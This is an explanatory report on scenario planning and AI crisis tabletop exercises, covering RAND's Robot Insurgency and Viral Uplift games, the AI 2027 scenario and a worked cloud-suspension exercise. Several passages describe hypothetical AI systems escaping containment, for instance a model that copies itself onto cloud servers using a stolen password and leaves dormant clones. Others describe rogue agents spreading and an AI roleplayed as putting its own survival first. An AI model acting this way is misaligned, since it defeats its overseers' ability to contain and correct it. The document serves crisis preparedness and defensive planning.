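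Regret also ignores probability. If the three crises are equally likely and the government wants the lowest average loss, general capacity is the best plan when the chance of no crisis is below 75%. Between 75% and about 81%, cyber defence is best because its loss is smaller if no crisis occurs. Above that, waiting is best. Someone who thinks a crisis is very unlikely could accept every loss in the table and still reject the plan with the smallest regret. To settle that disagreement, the two sides would need to discuss probabilities, and scenarios can do harm in that discussion.

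### What the experiments found

There is little evidence that scenario planning improves judgement. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on the subject, all with students. It also cites a field study in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but this may be because successful companies are more likely to adopt the method.

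In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker tested whether scenarios reduce overconfidence. MBA students chose strategic quantities, such as a profit margin or a market share, and gave a best guess and a range for each. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. However, the study had no control group, so they might have widened their ranges after any second look. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite in an experiment with a control group. Psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate up to five decades ahead, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who read none. The students in the two studies also differed in how well they knew the subject, so the results may conflict less directly than they seem to.

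Phadnis and colleagues tested scenario planning with executives, planners and other experts whom American transport agencies had invited to help judge investments in roads, ports and railways over a 30-year horizon. The experts filled in a questionnaire before seeing any scenario. In a one-day workshop, each group worked through a single scenario, and its members answered the questionnaire again. They then heard how the other groups had judged the same investments under other scenarios, and answered it a third time.

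Experts at a seaport judged 15 investments before and after a scenario workshop. Their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%, but 198 of their 285 individual judgements changed. The scenario they used seems to have influenced the direction. After one scenario, 63% of the changed judgements about investments that suited it had become more favourable, compared with 47% of changed judgements overall. People who had been certain at the start changed 37% of their judgements, compared with 71% for the group as a whole.

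The finding most useful to a crisis planner comes from a third workshop, where 27 experts chose how firmly to commit money to 13 types of infrastructure. After the experts had seen several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option, paying for specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%. A similar workshop might push officials towards general capacity, which is the flexible option in the government's problem.

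I would not put much weight on the exact sizes of these effects.

The workshops had no control group, and busy people often answer the same question differently a week later. The 351 pairs of answers in the third workshop came from 27 people, so they are not independent. The questionnaire itself pointed out which options were flexible, and the experts bore no responsibility for what they recommended. Above all, the study measures whether judgements changed, not whether they improved, which nobody will know for decades.

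The psychologist Philip Tetlock could check accuracy because he asked political experts about events that later did or didn't happen. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had some of them do a scenario exercise on whether Canada would break up. Collins reports the results in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. When the experts were asked only whether Canada would break up, their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. Tetlock then split the possible outcomes into many branches, with different election and referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony. The probabilities of the branches added up to 1.58 on average, though the total should still have been 1.0.

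The experts who were normally the best forecasters did worst. Tetlock calls them "foxes", people who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, unlike "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything. The foxes' probabilities added up to 2.09. When they had to bring the total down to 1, they didn't return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to Econlib (2006), the exercise led people to raise their odds for events that never happened, and foxes who specialised in the subject were the most susceptible.

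Officials who have spent a day imagining three disasters and one quiet future will go home with some sense of how likely a disaster is, and Tetlock's results suggest their estimate will be too high. A scenario planner can object that scenarios are for testing plans and that nobody should attach probabilities to them, but the officials will still form an impression. In the government's problem, that could be enough to change the decision.

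### Why a vivid story misleads

Imagine a scenario with five steps. A developer trains a model that can attack power grids, thieves steal it, they get it running on their own computers, they choose a national grid as their target, and the grid's defences fail. Suppose each step has a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have. A reader will find each step likely as they reach it, but the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

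Each detail added to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as written. People often judge the detailed version to be more probable, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Schoemaker thought planners could use this mistake, with a persuasive story offsetting people's overconfidence in the future they already expect. Tetlock's foxes show the risk of this approach, because they had less overconfidence to correct.

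A disaster could still be likely, because the 17% applies to only one route and attackers might reach the same grid by a dozen others. A planner who dismisses the whole danger because one scenario is improbable makes the opposite mistake.

### Scenarios about advanced AI

*AI 2027* is the best-known detailed story in this field. It follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. When evidence emerges that the latest system may be working against its developers, a committee of officials and executives must decide whether to keep using it. Humanity loses control in the ending where they continue, but stays in control in the one where they slow down.

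For anyone planning an institution's response, that committee is probably the most useful part. A government can ask who would sit on its own version, what evidence they would see and whether they could enforce a decision to stop. But the two endings share the same history up to the decision, so they offer only one account of how fast AI advances and who leads. A plan that depends on either gets only one test. (A tabletop exercise built on a single scenario has the same bias.)

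In December 2025 the writers published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. AI then advanced so quickly in 2026 that planners shouldn't rely on that date either. A three-year revision is serious for a forecast but much less so for a test of the committee's powers, just as Shell's scenarios were still useful when the disruption came two years early. The timing would matter, though, to a government that had put off creating those powers because it trusted the later date.

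Governments do make long commitments based on a single expected date. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, on the EU's current budget. When governments negotiated it, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050." By 2025, she expected this to happen in 2026. Negele and colleagues consider AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, and argue that this is enough for Europe to treat it as a serious planning scenario without settling on a year.

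Some planners use several contrasting futures to try to avoid relying on one predicted date. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day on five scenarios for 2030. The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are at the frontier.

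| Scenario | State of AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About the 2025 level, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced but short of AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | War at machine speed | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
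| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction or loss of power | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

This set covers a much wider range of futures than *AI 2027*, including one in which progress stops. It also shows how hard the last part of the method is, because the table matches each future with its own response, but a government has to act before it knows which future it is in. Promoting adoption makes sense in a stall, but in the Precarious Precipice too much adoption pushes people out of decisions. A regret table would put "promote adoption" into all five futures and show its drawbacks in each. Cass-Beggs and da Mota partly address this by suggesting identifying areas, such as nuclear launch, where governments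 may need to limit adoption. They describe the findings as preliminary.

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, but the organisers did not mean this as a 60% probability. They chose scenarios that would bring out neglected risks, and they included the stall, which they thought unlikely, to mark one end of the range. *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has a simpler set of four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These are easier to compare with evidence as it comes in, but they give less detail about who would have to respond to what.

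### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock argue in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020) that planners should combine scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. Scenarios cover the large questions but don't show which future is more likely. Forecasters can estimate probabilities well, but only for questions so precise that nobody could dispute the answer afterwards. "Will AI agents become dangerous?" is too vague to forecast well. "Will a power company publicly report before 1 July 2027 that an AI agent resisted a shutdown order?" is precise enough, but the answer alone wouldn't tell a minister what to do.

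Their solution is to write a cluster of precise, short-term questions for each scenario. For the rogue-agent future, the cluster might include the shutdown question and others about how many utilities run agents without a human operator, or whether a developer has found copies of its model on outside servers. If forecasters raise their odds on most of the cluster, that future has become more likely, and the government learns this before any of the events occur. Precise questions also make it harder for people to see signs of their favourite scenario everywhere.

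The approach suits the next year or two best. Scoblic and Tetlock say that Tetlock's top forecasters did 30% better than CIA analysts who had classified information, but that even the best forecasts are hard to distinguish from guesses three to five years out. A government deciding on a five-year budget would have to revisit its choice as the odds changed, which is another reason to prefer spending it can redirect.

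Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman turned this into a five-step procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint paper from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Planners agree on the issue, write scenarios and break them down into drivers and observable signals. They write questions based on the signals, keep those whose answers they would learn most from, and arrange the questions on a map. They then feed forecasters' odds back into the scenarios and re-examine their assumptions if a result surprises them. Finally, they brief policymakers at a time that fits the policymakers' planning cycle, and start again.

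Getting policymakers to use the results has been difficult. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes Foretell, an earlier project the center launched to make big-picture scenarios about technology easier to measure. Foretell moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which has since closed it. *Forecasting in Policymaking*, from the think tank fp21, cites a study of two American government forecasting efforts, which found that policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts. Wack had the same problem with two-thirds of Shell's decision centres and responded by finding out what worried the managers before writing anything for them.

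## How is an AI crisis exercise designed and run?

To turn a written scenario into an exercise, organisers must decide who will respond to it, what those people will know and whether their decisions will change what happens next. One compact option is the "Day After" format. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, its staff have used the format in hundreds of sessions on advanced AI.

### The Day After format

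In the version Smith and colleagues describe, ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. The session lasts two hours, and the players don't have to prepare. Each player speaks for a department's interests but needn't imitate its current head.

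The game has two turns, each with its own briefing and decisions. In turn 1, an expert presents intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and takes questions. The players then discuss their objectives, consider options that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and agree on what to recommend to the president. In turn 2, the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and the players repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks what they now think of their earlier advice.

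A good second turn changes the problem as well as raising the stakes. In RAND's European exercises, ministers first faced criminals misusing an AI model. Their own government had backed the model's developer, so they had some influence over the company. Turn 2 made that influence useless by introducing an equally capable rival model with few safeguards, whose weights anyone could download.

RAND sets its AI crises 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that anything the scenario doesn't mention is as it is today. This avoids a lot of argument about who is president or how capable robots are, but it also makes the scripts go out of date quickly. The Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, is set in late 2025 or early 2026.

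Some sessions end with a backcast, in which players reason backwards from the crisis to what earlier action could have prevented or softened it. The backcast made up a third of the work in the 1993 nuclear exercises. Groups of 6 to 12 worked through "The Day Of" and "The Day After", then went back months or years to "The Day Before", and Millot and colleagues had them write a memo to the president at every step. Making the backcast optional saves time, but it is the part of the exercise that covers decisions a government can still make.

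### How notes become findings

A dedicated notetaker records the discussion under three headings: key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are judgements that the players' decisions depend on, capabilities are things they wish the government could do, and playbooks are plans they wish somebody had written.

One need can produce a key issue, a capability and a playbook. In every run of the Robot Insurgency scenario, players asked whether the government could shut down particular robots, vehicles and control systems without shutting down all of them. RAND's analysts listed that uncertainty as a key issue. The matching capability was targeted shutdown, arranged with the companies that build and operate the machines, and the playbook covered how to do it without catastrophic effects on residents.

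The notetakers also record needs that players only imply, which requires some interpretation. A player who asks "Can we do that?" may have found a gap in the law or may just not know the law. If two notetakers wrote their lists separately and then compared them, they would at least find out how often they disagreed.

Analysts then compare the notes from several runs, since a need that comes up in every group is less likely to be one person's particular concern. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs, with 119 participants in all, of another RAND scenario about an AI-generated virus. But repetition only helps if the runs are similar. In the Robot Insurgency series, Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario and the options slightly as they went along, which sharpened the discussion but made the groups a little harder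 to compare.

### Free play

A Day After exercise moves on to turn 2 regardless of what the players decide in turn 1. Players can recommend asking China for help, but no one in the room has to respond on China's behalf.

In the early role-plays that Avin and colleagues ran, players chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything. A game lasted four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. In each turn, players negotiated, took private actions and then public ones, and heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. For example, a player could promise a rival a joint safety project during the negotiation, then secretly send spies to steal its research. The facilitator decided whether the theft succeeded, sometimes using a random number. In the debrief, the facilitator revealed anything still hidden, and players could dispute the rulings.

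The organisers wanted plausible surprises. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought the real person had only a 10% chance of doing.

RAND considered a two-sided game in 1993 but decided against it, because Millot and colleagues expected the games to diverge too much to compare players' strategies, and expected that running them would distract the researchers from watching. Avin and colleagues did have difficulty finding patterns across their unstructured games, so they made a more structured version, which grew into *Intelligence Rising*. It had eight fixed roles, split between two governments and two technology companies, and used dice to determine whether research succeeded.

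| | Day After | Free play |
|---|---|---|
| What moves the crisis on | The organisers' script | The players' actions and the facilitator's rulings |
| Who speaks for rivals | Usually nobody, so players guess | Other players, with goals of their own |
| Comparing groups | Fairly easy, because all of them face the same two situations | Hard, because each group creates its own situation |
| What it is good at finding | Information, powers and plans that decision-makers lack | Ways that secrecy, bargaining and competition upset a plan |
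| Main distortion | A good decision in turn 1 makes no difference to turn 2 | The facilitator's beliefs about the world determine what works |

The Day After also takes little of its players' time, which matters when they are deputy secretaries. The 52 sessions that Girven counted took about 27 player hours each, the equivalent of thirteen or fourteen people playing for two hours.

Each format is realistic in a different way. A Day After session resembles an actual meeting of officials, but the outside world doesn't react to what they decide. In free play the world reacts, but players may get through a year of diplomacy in less than an hour. A ministry that doesn't yet know what it lacks should probably start with the Day After. Free play is more useful once the ministry has a plan that depends on others' cooperation.

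### Choosing a question and a crisis

After a tabletop exercise held by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Lucas argued in *Thoughts* that "information sharing" was too broad a problem to examine, because there are many kinds of information and many pairs of organisations that might share it. He recommended asking what information each organisation lacks. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a game with 125 players but only two main questions: when does a cyberattack become a national security incident, and when and how should the Defense Department get involved? Questions about authority suit exercises well because participants can discover that more than one of them believes they have the same authority.

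Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest a way to choose questions for an exercise. They rate government capabilities against a library of scenarios, asking whether each would help, whether anything could replace it and whether a government could use it in time without preparing. In their pilot, mobilising institutions was useful in the most scenarios. When they counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright, containing a deployed model ranked first, at 32% of scenarios. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the ranking as tentative. The result is still a reason to hold a morning's exercise on who can suspend a model.

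The choice of crisis can bias the answer. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of FEMA's 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them. Their remedy is to choose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and write a scenario for every combination, which gives 2³, or eight, for each kind of threat. Few ministries will run eight exercises, but the grid makes it obvious if every crisis they rehearse has a villain. That would be a strange habit, given that 95% of the 169 AI incidents in an analysis cited by Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, were unintentional. (Those incidents became public between 1988 and 2021, so they say little about today's AI agents.)

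### Choosing the players and what they know

The same script can produce different discussions depending on who plays. In one run of the Robot Insurgency scenario, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. In another, all eleven were current or former government officials. Analysts may know more about AI, but officials are more likely to know which office would block a decision and why.

If the crisis involves private companies, their staff should take part too. Avin and colleagues found that most players had some idea of what a president can do, but not of what the head of a technology company or AI laboratory can do. In the 1990s, RAND's Day After exercises, described in *Strategic Information Warfare*, included people from telecommunications and information systems companies alongside senior national security officials.

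Organisers also choose how much to reveal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that opened with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, then added signs of foreign interference. Players played the roles of American agencies and China. Such ambiguity is realistic. Brennen, of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, says it can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong, so every system needs a plan for containing it in the meantime. An exercise can test that plan only if the first briefing doesn't reveal the cause.

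Listing options in the briefing can reveal as much to players as stating facts does. If the briefing lists "order the cloud provider to suspend the model", players will debate whether to do it and may never ask whether anybody has the power to. Leaving the option out tests whether they think of it and whether they can find the power to use it. RAND also plans to give players complete playbooks to criticise, which is a sensible way to use listed options once they have been written.

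### Playing the AI and setting the clock

In the Day After format, the AI usually does only what the briefing describes. It can't react to the players, so nobody learns whether it would have found a way around their response.

A person can play the AI instead. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI for an afternoon in a game based on *AI 2027*. Dice determined the AI's values, so the other players didn't know at the outset whether they could trust it. Adler's roll produced a system that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. But Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that his plans were probably all worse than a real one's, so a response that works against a human player may fail against an actual superintelligence.

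AI systems can now play the part themselves. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO Arctic wargame that tested whether an AI-powered adversary could pursue coherent goals over several turns while respecting limits on escalation. One motive was that human experts who can play an adversary are scarce and expensive, and bring their own biases. AI players should make free play much easier to repeat. But they would bring biases too, and many games against one model may only show how that model plays.

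The speed of the game clock matters most when an exercise is meant to test how quickly people respond, because organisers can measure delays only if participants actually wait through them. In Adler's game, a 30-minute round represented a few months. If that means three months, time passed over 4,000 times faster than normal, and a 40-minute delay in reaching a minister would last about half a second. Organisers can use such a game to study a long race between companies, but not to find out whether a government would act within hours. RAND's scenario skips a week between turns, so it also leaves out any delays during that week.

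### A worked design

The exercise is designed around the question "Who can order a cloud provider to suspend a model, and how fast?" Mengesha and colleagues describe a suitable crisis, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. They argue that imagining this crisis is enough to work out who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers that agency would need. The exercise tests whether the people concerned would all reach the same answers.

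Twelve players take part, each playing their real job if possible. They sit in separate rooms and can communicate only by phone and email, because in a shared room everyone would hear the first warning at once.

| Organisation | Players |
|---|---|
| AI developer | Head of security, lawyer, chief executive |
| Cloud provider | On-call engineer, lawyer, head of customer accounts |
| Government | Cyber agency duty officer, technology ministry official, government lawyer, minister |
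| Hospital software company | Operations manager |
| Foreign government | Cyber agency liaison officer |

A facilitator runs the session, and the developer, provider and government rooms each have a notetaker with a clock. A controller answers calls to anyone who isn't there, such as the police or the press, using a truth sheet that the organisers write beforehand to keep the answers consistent. In it, the model used a contractor's password to escape during an unsupervised test. One copy is running on 40 servers, and another is dormant in the same provider's data centre abroad.

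The lawyers in the exercise bring the actual statutes and contracts, and the provider's lawyer may refuse an order that doesn't name a legal power. If nobody can find such a power, its absence is a finding of the exercise. Players can reach the minister only through a private office, and the organisers set the delay by timing a call to a real one.

After a 20-minute briefing, play lasts 90 minutes in real time.

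| Minute | Who receives the inject | What they learn | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer and provider, separately | The developer sees that a file the size of its model left the test network for an address at the provider. The provider sees that one customer's server use has risen tenfold overnight. | Whether they put the two facts together, and who calls the government |
| 30 | Provider | The 40 servers are in the account of a company that handles bookings for 60 hospitals. Suspending the account takes five minutes, but isolating only those servers takes an hour. | Who can accept the damage or the delay |
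| 60 | Government | A foreign cyber agency has found a copy in its country. It asks everyone to leave the model alone so that its investigators can watch it. | Who chooses between watching and stopping, and whether an order applies abroad |

The last inject comes from Brennen's list of nine topics that an AI incident policy should cover, which includes "surveillance vs. interdiction". The list also includes who makes decisions and who is accountable for the response, and these may be different people.

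Most of the script is fixed, as in the Day After, so that organisers can compare groups. The one exception is that if the players suspend the first copy of the AI system without checking for others, the controller activates the copy abroad, and the foreign agency reports that it is running. This reflects Gruetzemacher's warning that an AI system working against its overseers may leave dormant clones that restart after responders think they have contained it.

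The notetakers record three times, each counted from minute 0, and one tally:

- **Time to first notification:** when one organisation first tells another that a model may have escaped. The notetakers time the first warning to the government separately.
- **Time to an agreed description:** when the developer, provider and government agree on what is running, where, and what suspending it would break. Each room writes down its answers every ten minutes. They needn't agree on the cause, which could take weeks.
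- **Time to decision:** when somebody with authority that the provider's lawyer accepts orders a suspension or rules it out. The provider may also act under its own contract, which counts as a decision but not as an order.
- **Number of conflicting orders:** how many pairs of instructions are in force at the same time that the provider cannot carry out together, such as "suspend the account" and "keep the hospitals online".

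Suppose two groups both give their first warning at minute 10. Group A agrees on a description of the incident at minute 50 and decides at minute 60. Group B agrees at minute 20 but doesn't decide until minute 80, after three conflicting orders. Group A was faster overall, but it spent 40 minutes working out what was happening. It would benefit most from a shared reporting form and an escalation threshold, which is a condition agreed in advance for treating an incident as a crisis. Officials in RAND's European exercises had similar trouble and asked for thresholds afterwards. Group B understood the problem quickly but then spent an hour finding out who was in charge, so it needs one person with clear legal power to decide.

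The notetakers should record how quickly the provider decided, what the decision disrupted, and whether it stopped both copies. A provider scored only on speed would do well by cutting off 60 hospitals in the first five minutes.

The same exercise can compare rival rules. RAND's *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* describes a tabletop exercise in which 12 to 24 people assess the risks that alternative command structures create and how well each structure withstands them. In the AI exercise, some groups could play under current law and others under a draft rule that lets the duty officer order a six-hour suspension without the minister. Each run needs new players, because anyone who has played before knows about the second copy. Several groups would have to play under each rule to separate its effect from differences between the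 players.

The remaining 40 minutes are for the debrief. The controller reads out the truth sheet, and the players in each room read out what they had written at minute 30. The facilitator then runs a backcast with a narrower question than usual, asking which single thing, put in place a month earlier, would have saved the most time. Players write down their answers before anyone speaks, so that the minister's answer doesn't sway the others.

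## What have exercises with government officials found?

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Players advise the US president after an unexplained cyberattack on vehicles and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles and other countries report similar attacks. By turn 2, set a week later, the rogue AI agents behind the attack have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories, and nobody understands why.

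*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players across the four runs, 17 of them current or former US officials. Eleven of the officials played together in the fourth run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so the findings partly reflect what analysts think officials would want.

### Why attribution decided the response

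Players in every run asked who had carried out the attack, which was to be expected because the organisers had left this out of the first briefing. The more useful finding is that the players' plans depended heavily on the answer.

| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to block Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
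| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads further | Necessary partner |

A government can't easily mobilise against China and ask for its close technical help in the same week, and a wrong guess about the culprit would be hard to undo. If the players mobilise and the culprit turns out to be a rogue AI agent, they have antagonised a country whose networks they need locked down, and perhaps started a war over a software failure. If they cooperate with China and it is the culprit, they have shown the attacker how much they know.

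If intelligence agencies think there is a 50% chance that China was responsible, a 30% chance that a rogue AI agent was, and a 20% chance that terrorists were, acting against the most likely suspect would be a mistake half the time. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the agents in this scenario keep spreading during the week it takes to identify them.

Attributing an attack takes coordination as well as technical work, because several organisations hold different parts of the evidence. Players pointed out that the government could see little of the agents' behaviour and would need information from whoever owned or ran the affected networks. After the Los Angeles attack, a carmaker might have a record of the commands its vehicles received, a cloud company might know who rented the servers that sent them, and an AI developer might recognise its own model. Chinese officials would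 know whether similar attacks had done real damage in China. But the carmaker would fear lawsuits, the developer would fear blame, and the Chinese officials would rather not reveal which of their systems had failed. They could therefore take a week to share what they know, even though they might all gain from sharing it.

Players therefore wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI agents quickly, find out where they came from and tell an accident from an attack. They weren't sure whether this should be a government team or a standing arrangement with AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players fast attribution in future runs, which would be a good test of whether attribution is the main obstacle to agreeing on a response.

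Other cyber exercises also suggest that governments respond more slowly when they are unsure who attacked them. In crisis games described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively the less sure they were that a government was responsible. One player said they had to "hurry up and wait". In Robot Insurgency, uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming instead made players favour aggressive, preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A real attack would probably create both kinds of uncertainty at once, so leaders would feel pressure both to strike early and to hold back.

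### What players would do whoever was responsible

Some players got around the attribution problem by looking for no-regret actions, steps worth taking whichever explanation proved true. They identified three:

- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and military assets, including command and communications systems
- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
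- preparing to neutralise robots, drones and driverless vehicles that could be dangerous

A "no-regret" step here is one that makes sense whoever the culprit is, but it can still do harm. Isolating a data centre, for example, also cuts off its ordinary customers, such as the hospitals in the cloud exercise above. Players knew this and asked for estimates of the economic and social damage their emergency measures would do. In every run, at least some players also wanted a plan for developing AI-based cyber defences during the attack, and that work might need some of the same data centres.

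The players also lacked the information to carry out these steps. They wanted to disconnect the most vulnerable infrastructure before the attacker reached it but didn't know which systems were most vulnerable. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, but categories such as energy and water were too broad to identify specific facilities to take offline, such as individual pumping stations.

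Shutting down dangerous machines raised further problems. Many of the machines are made abroad, so the government would need foreign manufacturers to cooperate. A shutdown command might not work on a machine that an attacker already controls, so some players wanted physical switches built in. In the two runs with a backcast on this subject, players worried about security and civil rights. A switch that can stop every delivery robot in a city would be valuable to an attacker or an abusive government.

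In turn 2, every group wanted to attack the rogue agent, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area. Every group also recommended large-scale coordination with companies, other governments and civil society. Players in only one run pointed out that the agent had probably compromised the networks they would use to coordinate. Response plans should still include a way to communicate that doesn't pass through those networks, because adding one would take little effort.

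Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to help by destroying dangerous machines. Others feared that civilians would destroy equipment the country needed for its recovery. The groups agreed that the government needed a messaging plan but disagreed about what the message should be.

### Crises without an attacker

According to Girven, RAND's series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise. In another scenario, Viral Uplift, the crisis begins with an accident rather than an attack. The release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) found that players' recommendations depended on how they judged four issues.

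Players debated whether AI is a "force multiplier" or a "game changer" for biological threats. A government can expand its existing defences if AI only helps people do familiar things faster, but those defences may be designed for the wrong threats if AI makes new kinds of weapon possible. Players also debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them, when to escalate or threaten retaliation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security.

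Threats of retaliation can deter a government from using a weapon, but they do less to prevent a laboratory accident like this one. They may also discourage whoever caused the accident from admitting it, even though early warning would save lives.

Across the ten runs, players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Spotting an unusual cluster of illness is useful whether the virus came from nature, an accident or an attack. Players also wanted better monitoring of who was acquiring these weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Those measures address the race for weapons more than the current outbreak.

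*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise that begins without any deaths. Players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading US company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players first had to decide whether either technical claim was credible. The Chinese programme might not meet its timetable, and the American company, which was asking for help, had an obvious interest in saying it had reached AGI. The players had no quick way to check, and they disagreed about what it would mean if someone had built AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move fast, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

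The players also disagreed about China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity would accept a smaller American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. In Robot Insurgency, evidence about the attacker could settle whether to confront China or cooperate with it. In Two Moonshots, better evidence would resolve only part of the disagreement, because the players also differed over which danger was worse.

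### When do cyberattacks become a crisis?

In the European exercises, by contrast, officials knew roughly what was happening but not how serious it was. RAND Europe ran the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each of three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' government had funded and publicly supported, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

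Governments deal with cybercrime every week, so the ministers had to decide when faster and more frequent attacks became a national crisis rather than a job for the police and the cyber agency. They had no agreed rule for this, and RAND reports that they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding.

Suppose, for example, that the attacks disrupt 10 organisations in the first week and 50% more in each week that follows, giving weekly totals of about 10, 15, 23, 34 and 51. No week looks very different from the one before, so each week a minister could argue for waiting for the next figures. By the fifth week, the attacks would be disrupting about five times as many organisations as in the first. If a rule agreed beforehand required the cabinet to meet once attacks disrupted 30 organisations in a week, the cabinet would meet in the fourth week without having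 to argue about the word "crisis".

An escalation threshold like this also solves a coordination problem between ministries, because no minister has to volunteer to raise the alarm. Without one, several ministers may privately believe that the situation is out of hand, but the first to say so takes a risk. The risk is unusually large in this scenario because acting against FlowGPT's developer means admitting that the government backed a dangerous product and turning on a company it regards as a national asset. The economy minister therefore has a strong reason to call the attacks routine.

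Choosing the threshold is harder than the example suggests. If it is too low, ministers will meet for false alarms and soon start sending their deputies. It also has to use figures the government receives promptly. The European officials found that they lacked even a baseline assessment of which infrastructure systems were most vulnerable to attacks of this kind, so they couldn't work out what to protect first.

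They also could not check the developer's risk assessments of FlowGPT, which it shared voluntarily and might have slanted in its favour. RAND suggests that governments use public funding and procurement to obtain better information from developers. In the exercise, however, public funding also gave the government a reason to protect the company. The approach would probably work best if officials wrote reporting duties into the original funding agreement, before a crisis gave either side a reason to withhold information.

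The government lost most of its leverage in turn 2, when the freely downloadable rival model appeared. To protect infrastructure, some players had proposed restricting access to FlowGPT, while others wanted to simulate attacks on critical systems to find their weaknesses. Only the simulated attacks would still help much after turn 2. A cabinet that had spent the first hour negotiating with FlowGPT's developer would have gained little from it.

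The officials found specific, practical advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than a general warning or silence. They disagreed about how widely to share what they knew with other governments. A small group of trusted allies can exchange secrets more safely, but criminals can use a downloadable model against any country, including unfriendly ones whose help might be useful. The officials needed international cooperation in either case and found negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun, so they wanted arrangements that governments could activate at short notice.

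Some players also saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting improvements. That may be realistic, but a government that relies on it won't have those improvements in time for the first crisis.

### Simulations in Washington

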